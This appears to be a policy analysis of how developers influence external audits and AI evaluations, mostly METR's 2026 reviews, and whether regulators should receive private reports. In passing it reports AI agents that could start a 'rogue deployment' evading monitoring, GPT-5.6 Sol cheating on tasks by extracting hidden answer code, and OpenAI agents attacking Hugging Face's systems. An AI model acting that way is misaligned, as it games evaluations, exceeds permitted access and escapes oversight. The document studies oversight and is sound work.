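The first assessment shows how a company can use a covering letter as a right of response. The consulting firm Protiviti examined the first six months of the new privacy programme and wrote more than 230 pages. In its covering letter, Facebook (2021) told the FTC that the report confirmed a "watershed moment" at the company and noted that "additional work" was necessary. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) quotes Protiviti's own phrase, "substantial additional work". The letter was not false, since it mentioned gaps and weaknesses, but an official who read only the letter would have got a milder impression. The flattering summary did little harm because the FTC also had the report, but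 under section 10A the regulator may receive only the company's summary.

The public saw much less of the assessment. Swift's employer, the news service MLex, requested it in August 2021 and received parts of it in September and December. The released version left out the explanation of the gaps and even the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, said the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from the company and the assessor.

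A complete report does not guarantee a quick remedy. The FTC later proposed changing the terms of its settlement with Meta again, in a *Proposed Decision and Order*. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* describes Meta's argument that a federal court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement.

A more recent settlement provides for more public disclosure. In August 2026, Meta agreed with a group of American states to ten years of commitments on teenagers' safety, with independent audits and public reporting of the findings, according to Protiviti (2026). How much the public learns will depend on what Meta may remove from the published findings and who checks the removals.

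### New York City: no report to the regulator

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent bias audit every year and post the results publicly, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. They don't have to send the audit to the city, so the regulator has to find the results on the employer's website, as the public does.

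New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for posted audits from 391 employers and found only 18. The law covers only some uses of these tools, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, so neither a job applicant nor the city can tell from a missing audit whether an employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it.

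New York City relied heavily on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, and received two in two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, and operators sent only three to the right place. These figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a vendor's blog.

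The same article reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Sending every audit to the city would have shown officials which employers had done one, but it would not have helped them notice flaws in the audits. A regulator of AI developers would likewise need people who can read a technical report critically, whoever receives it first.

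The department responsible has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more checks that aren't prompted by complaints. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement as a result.

### How long the findings take to arrive

Published dates make it possible to follow one report under each of the three schemes that involve a regulator.

| Audit | End of the period examined | Report finished | Regulator received it | Public could read it |
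|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, second DSA audit | 30 June 2025 | 1 September 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Late November 2025 |
| Meta housing advertisements, fifth review | 31 August 2024 | 30 October 2024 | At the same time as Meta | By January 2025 |
| Facebook, first FTC assessment | April 2021 | June 2021 | About 1 July 2021 | Parts in September and December 2021 |

In each case, the auditor finished about two months after the period under review ended. The companies' replies added little delay. X (2025) dated its reply to the second audit September 2025, the same month as the report, and Facebook sent its letter together with the assessment.

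Most of the delay comes from the length of the period the auditor examines. The second report that X (2025) published covers about ten months. If X had broken a rule in September 2024, the Commission might have read about it a year later and the public after 14 months. By then, an AI developer could have replaced the model. Shortening the developer's review from a month to a week would make little difference to such an annual report. A duty to report serious findings as soon as the auditor makes them would help far more.

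Neither the DSA's audit articles nor the housing settlement requires the auditor to warn the regulator about a danger before the audit report is due. The FTC order comes closest to such a requirement, but it puts the duty on Facebook rather than the assessor. Facebook must notify both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of confirming that another company has misused the data of 500 or more users.

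### What happened before the final report

Outsiders can check whether a platform did what it promised by comparing its DSA audit with its reply and the next year's audit, but they can't see the auditor's earlier drafts. When an auditor gives a platform a positive conclusion on systemic risk, the published report would look much the same whether the auditor found nothing wrong, looked only at the paperwork or dropped a criticism after the platform objected.

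In its letter, Facebook describes "real-time feedback" from the assessor that led to immediate improvements in several instances before the report was final. This is good for users, but it may also mean that some problems were left out of the final report. The FTC order guards against this by requiring the assessor to separately evaluate any safeguard that changes during the assessment period. The FTC would still have to inspect the assessor's files to know whether any problems were left out.

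FTC staff could use that power to estimate how often auditors drop true findings, a figure that none of these schemes has published. They could count the provisional findings in an assessor's files that are missing from the final assessment, then judge how many of those were true. They could publish the totals without revealing anything about Facebook's systems. Even a small sample would replace some of the guesswork.

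## How developers have reviewed and redacted evaluations of their own models

Outsiders can't see drafts of the audits that the Digital Services Act and the American settlements require, but METR, a non-profit evaluator that has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports, usually publishes the terms on which a developer checked its work and some of what changed as a result. METR's reports are evaluations rather than audits, and developers took part voluntarily. They read the findings before the public did, and METR describes no arrangement for sending the findings to a regulator.

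### Early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it may remove passages before publication. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the removed passages. An evaluator who has both versions can judge whether the cuts mislead the public. The Illinois law does not include this check.

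METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and published two versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences between them. The first version covered Anthropic's report as it stood on 11 February. Together, these documents are close to the record of changes that earlier sections recommended.

The next review, in May, was harsher. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, for reasons including the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Evidently, an evaluator can depend on a developer's goodwill and still publish serious criticism. However, Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not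 examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Four companies and a right to leave quietly

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used and monitored them, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

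METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

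However, each company could leave without explanation at any point before it approved the release of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst findings had left, the report would have described the other four accurately but made the industry as a whole look safer than it was. The report names four companies, and readers can't rule out that a fifth joined and left. Each company could also threaten to leave and take all its evidence with it, which gave it something close to a veto over its own findings. Nothing METR has published suggests that any company made such a threat.

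Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR told readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement, for example by making it slower to contest redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although these would be especially useful to a regulator deciding which companies to inspect.

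In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any careful editor would cut such a claim, but if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company, the report would be slightly too favourable even if every sentence in it were true. A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

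### Approval by OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff

The terms were stricter when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

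The understanding was informal, and METR pointed out that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Lawyers are an obvious choice to check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, who look after the company's reputation, had to approve the post if secrets were the only concern.

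METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a developer could gain from a dispute about method. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

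METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that published only one could give in to pressure from the developer over which to choose, without writing anything false. Publishing every defensible figure takes little extra work and leaves the developer with less to dispute.

### Drafts and tone in the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

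OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR did disclose these limits to readers.

Showing OpenAI early findings, rather than waiting until publication, clearly improved the investigation by giving the report more evidence and preventing at least one mistake. The original plan was for two days on site, but METR's first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to clarify them. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. On that third visit, they also learned that a word they had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name.

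OpenAI's comments also affected the text of the report, and the company could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases so that readers wouldn't mistake its interpretation for the agents' words.

OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than secrets, and METR edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Many of these edits may have made a complicated report easier to follow, but METR published no earlier version, so outsiders can't tell whether a given edit clarified a criticism or softened it. OpenAI had less formal power than in June, when it could approve the whole post, yet this time METR did change the tone. A contract therefore doesn't fully show how much influence a developer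 has.

METR said it had not wanted to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. In Tirole's model, the agent pays the supervisor to stay silent. A developer whose evaluator refuses payment can still offer future access, which a research organisation may value more than a fee.

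Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside analysis. OpenAI's account drew on the outside investigation, but METR did not see it before publication. METR therefore had no chance to correct mistakes in OpenAI's account, although OpenAI could correct METR's. A contract could fix this by giving both sides the same few days to check each other's drafts for errors.

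### The dispute over editorial control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) states that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

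Reuters relied on two unnamed people for its report, but the companies confirmed part of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and sign off on reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

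Anthropic signs off on new firms' reports on the grounds that inexperienced evaluators make mistakes. A factual-accuracy check would address those mistakes without letting Anthropic block a report.

OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with its promise. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI's September statement on editorial independence already acknowledged the need to protect confidential information. Deciding how much counts as confidential is difficult. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a developer trains a model could help a rival and explain why the model misbehaves.

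The companies also worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an engineer is less likely to admit a problem to an evaluator while a colleague takes notes, and an evaluator confined to one company depends on it more and can't compare it with others.

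Still, the fear of leaks is reasonable. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

### The terms that followed

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, partly to fulfil its commitments that September, which included the White House accord. Six METR staff have this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

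Those other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. So the evaluator with a financial reason to please Anthropic has less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no payment. If Anthropic had to restrict one of them more, restricting METR more would have served the public better.

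Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, the officials that bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, because both groups can watch decisions as people make them instead of reconstructing them from documents. But examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end the examination or redact what the supervisor reads, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. METR does tell the public more than a bank examiner would, though, because supervisors normally keep examination reports confidential. To match the examiners' role, METR would have to send its full findings to a regulator as well as publishing a redacted version.

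OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

A short delay can protect users while OpenAI repairs a flaw, and the assessor can refuse OpenAI's request for one. But an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. The contract could limit this pressure by setting a maximum delay and letting the assessor disclose OpenAI's request.

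### A veto not used and a redaction right used heavily

Two METR reports published about two weeks apart that autumn show that a developer's formal rights over a report are a poor guide to how much it will redact. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the 20 October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did neither. It had no veto over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

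The most likely explanation is that the evaluators had seen very different amounts of secret material. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the November assessment, evaluators equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent over 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

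An evaluator with this much access learns a great deal that would interest the developer's rivals, and nearly all of it is non-public. A developer that may redact only confidential information can therefore still remove most of the evidence. A report may also have no redactions because the evaluator saw little. A comparison of developers should consider how much of the evidence behind each conclusion readers can see, as well as whether the developer had a veto and how often it redacted.

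METR used its right to tell readers about the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was valuable because it showed readers that the main conclusions rested on material they would never read. But METR noted that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to conceal.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

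Readers can see part of the evidence for this. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But other analyses gave results from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader's confidence in "about twice" should therefore depend a good deal on the redacted evidence. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

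METR reported no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had also redacted material connected with this finding, which is very important for predicting the next few years.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

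The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion review, also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. A regulator with only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

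### Anthropic's refusal to a parliamentary committee

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the assessment and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December.

White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and agreed that the findings were serious and that the committee was right to examine them. But White refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

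In its reply, Anthropic did not offer the committee more limited access, such as a confidential briefing or letting an expert adviser read the evidence on Anthropic's premises. White mentioned Anthropic's collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute but did not say whether the institute had seen the redacted material. The institute already works with developers' confidential information, so it could read the evidence and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions, without disclosing the details.

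The exchange is a useful test of on-request access, where officials usually don't know what to ask for. METR had said publicly that important evidence existed and that Anthropic had removed it, and the committee asked about it within about three weeks. The notice of redaction told the committee what to request, but it was of limited use. The committee didn't get the evidence because it had no practical way to make Anthropic hand it over.

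### Whether the redactions were justified

Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons for the redactions. The company had discovered something about how to speed up AI research, or at least believed that its data would help others do so. If rivals learned it, they could catch up with Anthropic, and AI development might accelerate while Amodei was publicly asking the industry to slow down. Either motive alone could lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't infer the motive from what was redacted.

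This reason is much stronger against publication than against giving officials a confidential copy. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so the argument applies to it only if Anthropic can show that the information would probably leak, and White did not make that case. A leak is possible and would do permanent damage, but the risk depends on who holds the copy and how they store it. That is a reason to negotiate secure access rather than refuse it.

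Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry, argues in a personal essay that evidence should be public because companies need to know in detail how their competitors manage safety before they can agree on standards, and publication is the main way they learn from each other. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less from faster development, also need the evidence to take part in the debate. And if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one who is too friendly with the company.

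Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, whereas Anthropic redacts evidence to prevent that. These positions are partly compatible, because a method for monitoring agents is useful for safety, while a method for training models more cheaply mainly helps a rival. But the November assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and the best evidence on that may well be what a rival would most want. Cotra accepts that evaluators sometimes have to compromise. The published Hugging Face report omitted the investigators' code and the prompts they used in their analysis.

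Some critics also worry that evaluators are too close to the companies, and would expect them to understate the danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported another concern, that some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Critics with this concern would expect evaluators to exaggerate the danger. Published evidence is the best answer to both concerns, since readers could check the reasoning whatever they thought of the evaluators.

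METR defends its arrangements as a step towards something better. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with an evaluator in confidence and check that a report doesn't reveal them by accident. It also worries that stricter terms would lead developers to share less or stop inviting investigators. This worry is a stronger form of the candour objection, because a developer can decline a voluntary evaluation.

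METR's record supports part of this defence. It published a finding that an Anthropic report was inadequate, and in March and October 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. It also depends less on developers' money than most evaluators, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But METR says its wish for good relations influenced several judgement calls. An evaluator with less money, or one less willing to describe its compromises, would probably be influenced more, and readers would learn less about that influence.

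### What a regulator's copy would have changed

Sending the published report to a regulator and the developer at the same time would have achieved very little, since the regulator could read it on METR's website. The evaluator would have made a difference only by sending the regulator the private version on the day the developer received it. The value of the private version varies greatly between the five cases.

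| Evaluation (2026) | Developer's power | What METR reported changing or withholding | What a copy of the private version would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May | Redact or anonymise its own information; leave silently | Supporting details; minor edits for accuracy | Each company's findings, even if it later left |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approve the post | No changes to conclusions or tone | Protection if OpenAI had blocked a conclusion |
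| Hugging Face, August | Redact non-public information | Raw excerpts cut from over 100 to thirty; edits to emphasis and tone | The other excerpts and the original wording |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto or redact | Minor changes to wording and method | Probably little |
| Research acceleration, 5 November | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence | The missing evidence |

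A regulator that received the reports before the developers reviewed them would have benefited mainly from seeing more of their contents, especially those of the November assessment. METR published that assessment a week after its staff finished at Anthropic, and the Hugging Face report ten days after the investigators' last visit. Even if the developers' reviews took up all of that time, the regulator would have received each report only a week or so earlier.

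The regulator would also have needed people who could interpret the evidence, since researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure what much of it meant. If the regulator received a confidential copy, the outside scientists whom Cotra wants to involve could learn only that someone other than Anthropic and METR had checked the reasoning, which is still more than they have now.

If a regulator had received each report at the same time as the developer, some of these evaluations might never have happened. METR let companies leave the four-company pilot silently to keep good working relationships with them, and a company might not have joined if it knew a regulator would receive its private report. The regulator could then have received full reports on the most confident companies and nothing on the others. Where the law requires audits, companies can't decline to take part, so the case for giving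 the regulator a simultaneous copy is much stronger.

For voluntary evaluations, a sealed copy might be a workable compromise. The evaluator would give the regulator a sealed copy of its private report on the day it sent the report to the developer, and the regulator could open it only after a serious incident or with a court's permission. Developers would risk less by taking part than if officials read everything immediately. An evaluator tempted to drop a true finding would know that the regulator might later read the original.
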